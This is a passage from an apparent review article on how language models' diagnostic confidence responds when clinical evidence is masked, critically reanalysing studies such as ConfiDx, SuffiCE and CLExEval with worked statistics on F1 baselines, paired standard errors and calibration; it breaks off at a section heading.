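F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The article gives no baseline for F1, but one follows from its formulas. Half of the notes are uncertain, so a model that always answers "uncertain" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.667.

That is also the highest expected F1 available without reading the notes. *The Dutch Draw* (van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) proves that among rules that pick cases at random to label positive, labelling every case positive gives the highest expected F1. With P positive cases out of M, that score is 2P / (P + M). If only 13.6% of notes were incomplete, the baseline would fall to 0.24, so F1 scores from datasets with different shares of incomplete notes are not comparable.

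The four ConfiDx models have F1 scores from 0.644 to 0.709 on the main test set, some below the baseline and some above it. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are. F1 and recall are enough to calculate precision and, when half the notes are uncertain and half are complete, balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of uncertain notes flagged and the share of complete notes left unflagged. Any rule that ignores the text has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5.

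| | Recall | F1 | Precision (calculated) | Balanced accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "uncertain" | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Main test set, highest scores | 0.658 | 0.709 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Main test set, lowest scores | 0.594 | 0.644 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Minnesota hospital, average | 0.497 | 0.569 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Less common diseases, average | 0.471 | 0.497 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

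The calculated columns are approximate because they assume that the model with the highest recall also had the highest F1, and that the model with the lowest recall had the lowest F1. The last two rows also start from averages over four models. Still, the models are clearly better than guessing at detecting incomplete notes in the main test set, which F1 alone would not show. They are barely better than guessing on diseases absent from their training. A study that uses yes-or-no labels should publish all four counts (correct flags, false flags, missed notes and correctly unflagged notes) so that readers can calculate any of these scores.

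### What to report

The most direct result is the change in confidence within each matched pair. For patient i, let dᵢ be the confidence in the full case minus the confidence in the masked case. With n patients and an average change d̄, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

and a 95% interval is roughly d̄ ± 1.96 × SE. Miller recommends this paired calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for one model on two versions of a case. Suppose confidence falls by 7 points on average over 100 patients. If confidence varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20 points in each version, while the changes have a standard deviation of 15, the paired interval runs from about 4 to 10 points. Treating the two versions as separate groups would give about 1.5 to 12.5.

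If each patient has several masked cases, or the researcher repeats each question, the results from one patient are not independent. The 200 texts in CLExEval come from 40 patients. If a model's errors were the same on all five versions of a patient's case, the true standard error would be √5, or 2.2 times, as large as a calculation based on 200 independent texts. Miller's remedy for related questions is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

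SE = (1/N) √( Σ over patients (Σ over that patient's results (d − d̄))² )

where N is the total number of results. On one reading test with many questions per passage, this made the standard error three times as large. Another option is to redraw whole patients at random many times and see how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions that have several paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

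The ConfiDx intervals look too narrow even if the notes are treated as independent. Zhou and colleagues resampled the test set 200 times and do not mention keeping each patient's notes together. For the 409 notes on less common diseases, they report a diagnostic accuracy of 0.263 for one model, with an interval of 0.257 to 0.270. The standard formula for a proportion, √(0.263 × 0.737 / 409), gives a standard error of 0.022 and an interval of about 0.22 to 0.31.

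A study should report the same paired change for control edits. Subtracting one change from the other cancels out the confidence in the full case, so the researcher can separate the two effects by comparing the model's confidence on the control-edited text with its confidence on the masked text for each patient.

Results should also appear separately for each level of masking, with accuracy next to confidence. Ren and colleagues' six levels, from 1% to 100% of the text, are a good model, though levels based on clinicians' rankings would be more informative about the evidence. An overall average can hide a large error in one group of cases. Nazzal's model was underconfident overall, but in moderately strong Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting findings it was right 44% of the time with an average confidence of 73%. That group had only nine trials from three vignettes, so the exact gap is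 uncertain.

A full set of results for 100 patients might look like this (invented figures):

| Version | Correct | Average confidence | Fall in confidence from full case (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full case | 90% | 92% | – |
| Control edit | 90% | 90% | 2 points (0 to 4) |
| Redundant finding removed | 88% | 86% | 6 points (3 to 9) |
| Decisive finding removed | 50% | 85% | 7 points (4 to 10) |

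Removing the decisive finding (last row) lowers accuracy by 40 points but confidence by only 7, leaving the model overconfident by 35 points. Confidence also falls by 2 points after an edit that removes nothing relevant, and removing a redundant finding lowers it almost as much as removing the decisive one. A study that published only the 7-point fall could truthfully report a statistically significant response to missing evidence without revealing any of this.

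## What models do when evidence is removed

Models not trained on masked cases usually get fewer diagnoses right when evidence is removed. They often fail to notice that evidence is missing, even when asked about it, and their confidence tends to change by the wrong amount. Most of the models with published results date from 2024 and 2025. The newest are gpt-5.5, from Nazzal's August 2026 paper, and Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, from the October 2026 paper by Li and colleagues. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may do better.

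### Recognising a gap

In the ConfiDx study, Zhou and colleagues tested four open 70-billion-parameter models on the hospital notes before training them: Llama-3.1 (2024), a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on outputs of its R1 model (2025), and the medical models Med42 and BioLLaMA. Each model had to name the disease and say whether the note left the diagnosis uncertain. The DeepSeek version did best but recognised only 5.7% of the uncertain notes, about 140 of the 2,437 in the main test set.

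Even those 140 were probably luck. The same model had an F1 of 0.102, and its precision follows from the two figures:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.102 × 0.057 / 0.012 ≈ 0.5

The model called nearly every note certain, and the few it flagged as uncertain were about as likely as the rest to have evidence missing. Half of the notes in the test set are uncertain, so flagging notes at random would also give a precision of 0.5.

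Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can't check the criteria until it has identified the right disease, and these four did so in only 20% to 22% of notes. A second test removed this obstacle by giving five larger models 20 published case reports, each with the correct diagnosis and its criteria. The models had to decide whether the evidence was sufficient. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (early 2025) scored 0.45, and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) scored 0.65. The average for all five, including GPT-4o (August 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), was 0.52.

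With only 20 reports, the ranking means little. The best score, 13 out of 20, has a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.82, which includes the 0.50 that a coin toss would average if half of the reports had evidence missing, as in the hospital notes. The test also measures rule-checking more than confidence, because the models already knew the answer. For instance, Claude missed a case from a separate set of journal reports in which the masked text no longer met the criteria for cardiac arrest and could also have described a faint, but it was not asked how likely a cardiac arrest was from that text alone.

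Watanabe and colleagues tested newer models on a similar skill, using scenarios built around clinical scoring systems. The table compares a plain prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and warned against guessing.

| Model | Declined when the answer was open: plain / warned | Correct when the answer was still definite: plain / warned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 11% / 57% | 85% / 85% |
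| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 43% / 67% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 57% / 77% | 93% / 93% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 64% / 86% | 81% / 62% |

In tests by Watanabe and colleagues, six of the eight models declined to answer more often when they should, and lost no accuracy on cases that still had a definite answer. These results are more hopeful than the paper's conclusion that fewer premature answers inevitably mean more needless refusals, though that was true of Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2's entire gain came from reasoning step by step. Asking the models afterwards whether their answers were correct didn't help.

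### Removing details and offering a way out

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing evidence separately from the effect of letting the model abstain, which other studies combine. They used multiple-choice questions from US licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question had four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one from which GPT-4.1-mini had removed the key details, and one with both changes.

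They measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. One version of the method works as follows:

1. On 30% of the questions, take 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct option.
2. Find the threshold q that 90% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For each remaining question, keep every option whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at most q.

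The resulting sets contain the correct option about 90% of the time, and a larger set means more uncertainty. If q is 0.8, for example, the set keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. If a model gives 70% to a heart attack, 25% to reflux and 5% to a lung clot, its set would contain heart attack and reflux.

Removing the key details enlarged the sets only slightly. Adding the option to abstain enlarged them much more for most models, though GPT-4.1 was among the exceptions. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning hardly changed how often the models abstained.

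However, set size is an awkward measure for this comparison. An extra option can enlarge the set even if the model is no less confident in the diagnosis. The threshold also depends on how often the model is wrong. If Machcha and colleagues recalculated it for each version, a model that made more mistakes after the removal but stayed equally confident would get a higher threshold and larger sets. Some of the small increase after removal may therefore reflect lower accuracy rather than lower confidence.

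Models generally abstained most when case details were missing and the option to abstain was available, so they respond to missing evidence to some extent when the answer format allows it.

A model that can ask for more information may not do so when it should. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern suggests the wrong answer, and 53 of them include an option to seek more data. In one, a lethargic patient takes a blood thinner but has no brain. GPT-4o suspected bleeding in the brain, which is impossible in this patient, when the right choice was to take more history. The best model in the study, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. When asked the same question repeatedly, the leading models also gave the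 same answer more often than their accuracy justified. These questions aren't masked cases, and Kim and colleagues designed them to mislead models, so the scores are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen on ordinary notes.

### How confidence changes

Nazzal's artificial cases give the most encouraging result. The table shows the results for gpt-4.1-nano (April 2025), a small model, on his clear cases and on those with missing information.

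| Evidence in the case | Confidence, clear / missing | Accuracy, clear / missing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Alzheimer-type | 85% / 78% | 100% / 100% |
| Moderate, Alzheimer-type | 85% / 69% | 100% / 78% |
| Undecided | 70% / 64% | – |
| Moderate, depression | 81% / 71% | 100% / 100% |
| Strong, depression | 85% / 75% | 100% / 100% |

Confidence was lower at every level when information was missing. The largest difference, 16 points, was in the only group where accuracy also fell. Each figure comes from nine trials on three vignettes, and the vignettes with missing information describe different patients from the clear ones, so a fall of this size in one group could be partly due to chance.

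When asked whether it needed more information, the model also answered correctly in all 45 trials where information was missing. That result is far from the 5.7% in ConfiDx, but the tasks differ. Nazzal's texts are short, and he built them from a bank of features that includes "missing-information cues", so a text may state outright that something is missing. The model was also wrong in six of the nine clear cases of moderate depression, presumably because it asked for information it didn't need.

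Average confidence over the five levels was 81% in clear cases, 77% in cases with conflicting evidence and 71% in those with missing information. After Nazzal used a regression to adjust for the strength of the evidence, missing information still lowered confidence by 4.8 points, but conflicting evidence lowered it by only 0.1. He concludes that the model responded properly to missing information but not to conflicting evidence.

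That reading may be too harsh. If the feature weights already count low mood against memory loss, conflicting features already lower a case's total, and a model that bases its confidence on that total doesn't need to lower it further. The clearer failure is the overconfidence in moderate Alzheimer-type cases with conflicting features (72.8% confidence, 44.4% accuracy). The five wrong answers in that group had an average confidence of 70%. The model also favoured depression in the undecided cases, so it seems to have given the depressive features too much weight.

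Misleading findings can also continue to affect a model's diagnosis after it receives better evidence. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, strong misleading evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak misleading evidence did. The extra confidence in the wrong diagnosis remained after the model had received all the original findings.

The newest model in Nazzal's comparison, gpt-5.5, got every scorable case right, including those with missing information. Its average confidence was only 78.6%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Its confidence varied with the evidence, but these cases are too easy to show whether a model like this becomes less confident when it starts to make mistakes.

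Li and colleagues avoided that ceiling by using harder cases and comparing versions of the same patient's record. Their change correlation measures whether confidence rises more when added evidence improves the model's answers more. The table gives this correlation for two ways of obtaining confidence from untrained models: asking for a number, and reading the probability of the letter that stands for "sufficient".

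| Model | Emergency admissions: number / letter | Exam-style cases: number / letter |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.25 / 0.32 | 0.37 / 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.36 / 0.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.45 |

A correlation of 0.25 means that changes in success account for only about 6% of the variation in changes in confidence (0.25²), and a correlation of 0.37 means 14%. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because ten sampled answers give a noisy success rate and success barely changed between most versions of the emergency admissions. Still, the probability of the answer letter did better than the stated confidence in all six comparisons, so the models' output probabilities contained information about the evidence that was missing from the stated number, which is normally all a doctor using a chatbot would see.

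Model size made little difference to the correlations reported in the letter. Li and colleagues ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, so these results may understate how well the models perform with it on.

In the case of the baby with Hirschsprung disease, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence, read from the letter, stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 while its success rate ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. By the formula in the previous section, the average squared error over the five versions of the record is 0.255. Being too confident on average accounts for 0.151 of this, and failing to follow the changes in success rate accounts for the other 0.104. A model that gave the same confidence every time would have 0.112 for the second part. Qwen's confidence rose as the evidence improved, but this reduced the second part by only 7%.

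Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to 500 exam questions without removing any information from them. The strongest warning said that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis. GPT-5 (August 2025) was right 82% to 84% of the time whatever the warning, with confidence slightly below its accuracy, while GPT-4o was overconfident. Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely insensitive to the loss of clinical information, but the questions had lost none, so it was reasonable for confidence to stay the same. In Andrew's study of patient timelines, however, Mistral stopped answering when a notice falsely said that evidence was missing.

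### How much accuracy falls

Even a perfect diagnostician would get fewer cases right when evidence is masked, so a drop in a model's accuracy is not in itself a flaw. The size of the drop matters because it shows how much the model's confidence should have fallen.

Wong and colleagues measured it for Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) by removing one type of information at a time from their 469 cases.

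| Information removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 19.8 points |
| Imaging | 16.6 points |
| Symptoms | 7.2 points |
| Physical examination | 7.1 points |

Removing test results had the largest effect, as one would expect in cases where doctors used tests to settle the diagnosis. Removing symptoms had a small effect, but symptoms may add little once a case report lists a biopsy and a scan. The result therefore doesn't show that symptoms are unimportant in a clinic.

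When the researchers masked all six categories together, accuracy fell by about 29 points. They also report a 54% relative rise in errors, which implies that accuracy dropped from roughly 46% to 17%. The four separate losses add up to 51 points, far more than the joint loss. One likely reason is that some diagnoses need both a blood test and a scan, so removing either one causes a misdiagnosis, and the same case counts toward both losses.

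Newer models also did poorly with so little information. On one of the three datasets, Wong and colleagues masked all six categories in each case, then let models ask follow-up questions without special guidance. GPT-5.1 (November 2025) reached 48% accuracy and Llama-3.3-70B reached 41%. In dialogues of this kind, Llama's expected calibration error was 0.37, and its confidence often stayed high when its diagnosis was wrong.

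### How much of the fall is due to missing evidence

The largest published drop in accuracy is in CLExEval, where Ajmal M. and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the original narratives to 32.5% on the most heavily masked versions. The researchers attribute this to a lack of information, but part of the drop comes from removing the name of the disease, which the original narratives contain.

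The size of that part is inferred from another of their results, the share of wrong answers in each version for which the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the model's reasoning. For GPT-4o-mini, the shares are 100%, 85.7%, 53.3%, 71.4% and 63.0%, and 68.6% overall for 86 wrong answers. Each version has 40 cases, so the only whole numbers of wrong answers that fit are 2, 14, 15, 28 and 27. The same reasoning gives 9, 16, 21, 23 and 31 for HuatuoGPT-o1.

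| Version | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original narrative | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Level 0: name removed | 65.0% (inferred) | 60.0% (inferred) |
| Level 1: strongest clue also removed | 62.5% (inferred) | 47.5% (inferred) |
| Level 2: two strongest clues removed or made vaguer | 30.0% (inferred) | 42.5% (inferred) |
| Level 3: major clues removed or generalised | 32.5% | 22.5% |

The inferred figures agree with a separate remark by Ajmal M. and colleagues that GPT-4o-mini fell behind HuatuoGPT-o1 at Level 2. If the figures are right, 30 of the 62.5 points GPT-4o-mini lost went when only the name was removed, so missing findings did not cause nearly half of the drop. Masking can explain only the fall from 65.0% to 32.5%, which is still large.

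Nearly all of the remaining fall came at Level 2. Removing the strongest clue lowered GPT-4o-mini's count by a net of only one case, whereas weakening the second as well lowered it by 13. The two clues probably overlapped in many patients, so either was enough. Researchers who stopped at Level 1 might have concluded that the model did not use the strongest clue.

Ajmal M. and colleagues write that 27.5% of GPT-4o-mini's correct answers at Level 3 were recoveries, meaning the model had failed with more information and then succeeded with less. But the model gave 13 correct answers at Level 3, and no whole number out of 13 equals 27.5%. Since 11 of the 40 cases is 27.5%, the figure may be the share of cases with at least one recovery. An unsure model is likely to recover sometimes by chance, so recoveries are weak evidence for the researchers' explanation that long texts distract the model.

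### Fluent answers to masked cases

At Level 3, experts gave GPT-4o-mini an average of 0.881 out of 1 for communication but 0.453 for diagnostic precision. A doctor who judged the answers by their writing would therefore trust many wrong ones.

The communication score covers clarity, structure and professional presentation. The prompt told the model to state any uncertainties, so a clear answer that included doubts could have earned full marks. The high score therefore doesn't show that the model was overconfident, and CLExEval has no measure of stated confidence that would show whether it was.

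GPT-4o-mini's reasoning included the correct diagnosis in 59 of its 86 wrong answers. Ajmal M. and colleagues take this as a sign that the model often considers the right disease without committing to it. But the prompt required three to five candidate diagnoses, so the model could have listed the right one without much reason to prefer it. Listing the right disease second may be the best anyone could do with a heavily masked case.

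Good writing can also mislead automated graders, which many of these studies use. Ajmal M. and colleagues took 142 ratings in which experts had failed an answer on one of seven criteria, then gave language models the correct diagnoses and had them grade the same answers. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of them, and HuatuoGPT-o1 passed all 138 for which it gave a valid score. GPT-4o-mini was much stricter about the diagnosis itself, passing 15.5% of wrong diagnoses. Accuracy figures from a language-model grader may therefore be somewhat too high, but probably by less than the 47.9% pass rate suggests.

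### Which findings change the diagnosis

In an audit published in July 2026, Liao and colleagues looked at how individual findings affect a model's preference for a diagnosis. They tested five small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each: Qwen2.5, OpenBioLLM, MedGemma, BioMistral and Med42. With all the evidence present, the models were right in 55% to 74% of the structured DDXPlus cases.

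Most of the effects made clinical sense. On DDXPlus, 87% to 90% of the total strength of the interactions came from findings that plausibly supported the diagnosis or that favoured a competing one. Five medically trained reviewers, who did not know which model had produced each interaction, judged 111 of 130 strong interactions valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. Liao and colleagues deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 is not an error rate.

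All 11 invalid interactions came from a group of 20 that involved absent findings. In some of them, the statement that a patient had not travelled recently raised a model's support for a diagnosis of asthma attack or Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Removing such a statement would lower the model's confidence, and a researcher who checked only whether confidence fell would count this as proper use of evidence.

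The family history of myasthenia gravis shows the opposite problem, a relevant finding with too much influence. Deleting it lowered Qwen's margin for the disease by 9.5 on a natural-log scale, so the disease's odds relative to the closest competing diagnosis fell by a factor of about 13,000. These odds aren't calibrated, but a relative's illness could hardly justify such a large change. Qwen still ranked the disease first, so measuring only accuracy would have shown no effect.

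Removing a finding can also improve a model's diagnosis. When Liao and colleagues deleted the skin findings from a case of influenza, the correct diagnosis rose from second place to first. In a case of lupus, where a rash is evidence for the diagnosis, the same deletion lowered the margin by 7.5.

Removing findings one at a time accounted for only 18% of the strength of the top interactions, and also removing pairs brought the total to 46%. Removing single findings revealed none of the 11 invalid interactions, and adding pairs revealed four. The comparison favours the fuller audit, which used combinations of up to three findings, because the reviewers' sample came from that audit's output.

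## Training models on masked cases

Models not trained for this task miss most of the gaps that masking creates, so researchers have also used masked cases to train them. ConfiDx learns to label hospital notes as certain or uncertain, while SuffiCE, a newer method, trains a model to predict how likely it is to diagnose a case correctly. Both outperform models without such training on the kind of text used to train them. It is harder to establish whether the models learned to weigh medical evidence or to recognise edited text.

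### How ConfiDx learns

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the same four open models that they had first tested without training. Fine-tuning means continuing a finished model's training on examples of a particular task. They used 17,057 notes, half of them masked, and kept another 4,874 for the main test. Each training example pairs a note and an instruction with the correct output. The instructions cover four subtasks:

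1. Name the disease.
2. List the findings that support it.
3. Decide whether the evidence is sufficient.
4. If it isn't, name the criterion that lacks evidence.

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For subtasks 1 and 3, the loss is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. For the two explanation subtasks, it measures how well the model's list overlaps the reference list, because the two lists can differ in length. One model learns all four subtasks together, and Zhou and colleagues report that each subtask contributes to its overall performance.

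The case of acute liver failure in the preprint by Zhou and colleagues shows the intended effect of training. Before training, Llama-3.1 diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), cited five blood values as support and rated the evidence sufficient. After training, it diagnosed acute liver failure, rated the evidence insufficient and correctly identified the missing line about cirrhosis.

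### What ConfiDx gained

The untrained models recognised at most 5.7% of the uncertain notes. The table shows the results after training, next to those of a model that always answers "uncertain".

| Test set | Uncertainty accuracy | F1 | Missing evidence named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.594–0.658 | 0.644–0.709 | 0.214–0.245 |
| Second hospital (average) | 0.497 | 0.569 | 0.162 |
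| Unseen diseases | 0.471 (average) | 0.497 (average) | 0.142–0.187 |
| Always "uncertain" | 1.000 | 0.667 | – |

F1 scores exceed the baseline of 0.667 only on the main test set, and not for every model there. The balanced accuracy calculated earlier shows that the models still do better than guessing on that set, but only barely better on unseen diseases. For those diseases, they may have learned little more than that about half of all notes are uncertain.

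The explanations are also weak. The best model recognised 65.8% of the uncertain notes but named only 24.5% of the missing evidence. If each note had one gap, the model would have identified the right gap in at most 37% of the notes it correctly flagged. But clinicians who graded explanations for 100 masked notes saw an improvement after training. Before training, Llama-3.1 received the lowest of five grades on 69 notes and Med42 on 75. After training, they scored above 2 on 50 and 53 notes, respectively.

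An experiment on the amount of training data raises another doubt. Uncertainty accuracy was 0.147 after training on a random 10% of the training notes, but rose to 0.533 when Zhou and colleagues duplicated a 10% sample until it was as large as the full set. Most of the gain therefore came from longer training on about 1,700 notes rather than from additional patients. The models may need few examples to learn the criteria, or they may just have learned to answer "uncertain" more often. Uncertainty accuracy can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't count false alarms.

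### The clinician study

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether ConfiDx helps doctors, using the 200 notes on unseen diseases that two experts had diagnosed. The model received the experts' diagnosis for each note and produced its own answers, which the experts considered before answering again. The experts improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty and by 26.3% at explaining it, but their diagnoses hardly improved.

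ConfiDx was near chance on these diseases, and the experts outperformed it on all four subtasks, but it could still help them, probably because they supplied the diagnosis. On its own, it named the right disease in only 26% to 29% of such notes, so it often used the wrong criteria. With the experts' help, it agreed with 148 of their 162 correct diagnoses. The results on 20 published case reports are consistent with this explanation. That test supplied the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and the trained models scored 0.80 to 0.90, compared with an average of 0.40 for untrained models of the same size.

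But the experts also read every note a second time, and Zhou and colleagues describe no comparison group that reread the notes without the model. Some of the gain could come from rereading, or from a reminder to check for gaps. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the approach makes language models more useful in the clinic and helps physicians recognise uncertainty. That is plausible, but two experts rereading old notes are weak evidence for it.

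### How SuffiCE learns

Instead of a yes-or-no label like the one in ConfiDx, Li and colleagues use a graded target in SuffiCE, short for Sufficiency Confidence Estimation. The training has four steps:

1. Make several versions of each case by showing the history with different combinations of the examination, imaging and other tests.
2. Sample ten diagnoses for each version from an unchanged copy of the model.
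3. Take the share of correct diagnoses, p̂, as the target for that version.
4. Train the model's probability of choosing "answer" over "seek more", c, to match p̂.

The loss for one version is

L = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c).

Suppose four of the ten diagnoses are correct, so p̂ = 0.4. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.77 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.70 at 0.51, and it reaches its minimum of 0.67 at 0.4. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero shows that the minimum is always at c = p̂. Ten answers give a noisy target, but the loss is linear in p̂, so the noise averages out and the best confidence is the true success rate p.

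Li and colleagues also prove that the average squared error in confidence is at most half the gap between the average loss and its lowest possible value:

average of (c − p)² ≤ ½ (average loss − minimum loss).

The left side includes the error in a case's average confidence and the error in how confidence changes between versions of the case, so reducing the loss lowers the limit on both. This limit applies only to the versions used to compute the loss, so training on full cases alone does not guarantee a limit on the errors for masked ones.

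### What SuffiCE gained

Training improved the Brier score of all four models on every dataset, by 20% to 60%. The change correlation (how closely changes in confidence follow changes in success) rose from 0.25–0.35 to 0.39–0.47 on the emergency admissions and from 0.37–0.45 to 0.47–0.63 on the exam-style cases. Kimi K2.6's gain on the exam-style cases was small, from 0.41 to 0.47, and the result varied by about that much between training runs.

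Some of the improvement is possible without training on masked cases. Platt scaling adjusts every confidence with the same two-parameter formula, without changing how the texts rank by confidence. SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by only 5% to 28% compared with Platt scaling. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B only on full cases, for the same number of steps.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Brier score: emergency / exam-style | Change correlation: emergency / exam-style |
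|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.124 / 0.268 | 0.25 / 0.37 |
| Platt scaling | 0.110 / 0.134 | 0.25 / 0.51 |
| Full cases only | 0.130 / 0.131 | 0.25 / 0.55 |
| All versions | 0.098 / 0.107 | 0.39 / 0.63 |

On the emergency admissions, confidence followed the evidence more closely only after training on all versions. On the exam-style cases, training on full cases alone gave about 70% of the gain in change correlation. Some of the advantage of masked cases could come from the greater variety of texts, because 140 admissions provide 840 versions but only 140 full texts. A researcher could check this by training on 840 full cases from different patients.

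The newborn with Hirschsprung disease shows what changed for one patient:

| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Complete record | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

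The average squared error falls from 0.255 to 0.022. The part caused by confidence not changing in step with success falls from 0.104 to 0.015. The model is still overconfident by 30 points when it has only the history, but it no longer treats the X-ray as proof.

Li and colleagues conclude that SuffiCE recognises which evidence settles a diagnosis. This case supports that conclusion less than it appears to, because the biopsy report contains the words "consistent with Hirschsprung's disease". A model that had only learned to be confident when a report names a disease would show the same jump in confidence. A fairer test would keep the biopsy finding that nerve cells are absent and delete the disease's name.

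### Learning the marks of masking

A model could also do well after training by detecting the editing. In ConfiDx, the masked notes are labeled "uncertain", so a model could predict the label from any reliable trace of masking. SuffiCE is less exposed to this problem because its target is the model's success rate on each case, which can be high for a masked case and low for a full one.

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* tests this kind of shortcut directly in fact-checking. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to decide whether a passage supports a scientific claim, refutes it or contains too little information. Between training runs, they changed only how they made the examples with too little information. The table gives F1 for recognising those examples.

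| Training examples with too little information | Test on placeholders | Test on related but insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.847 | 0.793 |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 |
| Related passages only | 0.920 | 0.834 |
| All five editing styles | 0.955 | 0.817 |

After training on placeholders, the model scored perfectly on other placeholders but lost its existing ability to recognise when related passages were insufficient. Training on a mix of masking styles prevented most of this loss. Three smaller models trained on placeholders also scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on related passages in all 15 runs. When one of these models was trained on unrelated passages instead, it recognised only 22% of the related but insufficient passages. An earlier paper, *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022), reports high scores for specially trained models on unrelated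 evidence, which is easier to recognise as insufficient.

The ConfiDx models probably didn't learn a mark this obvious. If every masked note contained the same placeholder, the models should have recognised nearly all of them, including notes about unseen diseases and notes from the second hospital, but their scores fell to near chance on the unseen diseases. They more likely learned which phrases usually appear in complete notes about each of the 12 training diseases. This would help with those diseases, but it isn't a general ability to judge evidence.

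Subtler traces remain possible. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCheck*, studied questions that require facts from two passages. For example, one passage might name a film's director and the other might give that director's birthplace. They compared three versions:

- The original, in which the passages fit together.
- A broken version, in which the second passage names someone else, so the question has no answer.
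- A control edit, in which both passages name the new person, so they still fit together.

A simple classifier trained on a language model's internal state ranked the original above the broken version in 97% of pairs. But it ranked the control edit above the broken version in only about 48% of pairs, no better than guessing, so it had apparently learned to detect the unexpected name.

The result depends on the data and the edit. On a second set of questions, most of the trained systems responded more to the broken link than to the edit, while on a third, five of six responded more to the edit. The control also changed two passages, while the broken version changed only one. When Han and colleagues matched the number of edits on another sample, the same classifier preferred the intact version in 68% of pairs instead of 30%. The experiment shows that a system can have this problem despite a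 near-perfect score, but not how common the problem is.

Deleting text also leaves traces. In the same study, a classifier using only features such as word overlap and length could tell the original from a version with a deleted passage in 92% of pairs. SuffiCE leaves out whole sections of a case, so a model could learn to be confident whenever a test section is present. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared only cases that showed the same sections. Among these, the correlation between Kimi K2.6's confidence and its success on the emergency admissions rose from 0.22 to 0.50 with training, a gain that counting sections can't explain. For Qwen3.5-4B on the exam-style cases, however, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

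### New patients, diseases and notes

A test is also too easy if the model has trained on another version of the same case. If the full chest-pain case is in the training set and the version without the angiogram is in the test set, the model could recognise the patient and remember that there was an angiogram. Li and colleagues prevented this by keeping all versions of a case in the same set. They also split the exam-style cases by diagnosis, so the gains on those cases hold for diseases absent from the training cases.

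Zhou and colleagues divided their notes at random and don't mention grouping them by patient. Even without matched pairs, one patient can have several hospital stays, so notes about the same person may be in both the training and the test set. The second hospital's notes avoid this problem because they come from different patients. Scores were lower there, but the notes are also shorter and written in a different style, so the drop doesn't measure how much the random split raised the original scores.

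SuffiCE's gains also shrink on a new dataset. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on emergency admissions and tested it on exam-style cases, the change correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.40, far below the 0.63 it reached with exam-style training. When they trained it on exam-style cases and tested it on emergency admissions, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.32, but the Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167. The trained model's overall confidence stayed close to the success rate in its training data. A hospital would therefore need to recalibrate the model on local cases, including patients who have none of the diseases in the training set.

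Neither team tested its models on notes that were incomplete for ordinary clinical reasons. The second hospital's uncertain notes were also made by masking, and Li and colleagues assembled all their versions in advance.

### An experiment that would decide it

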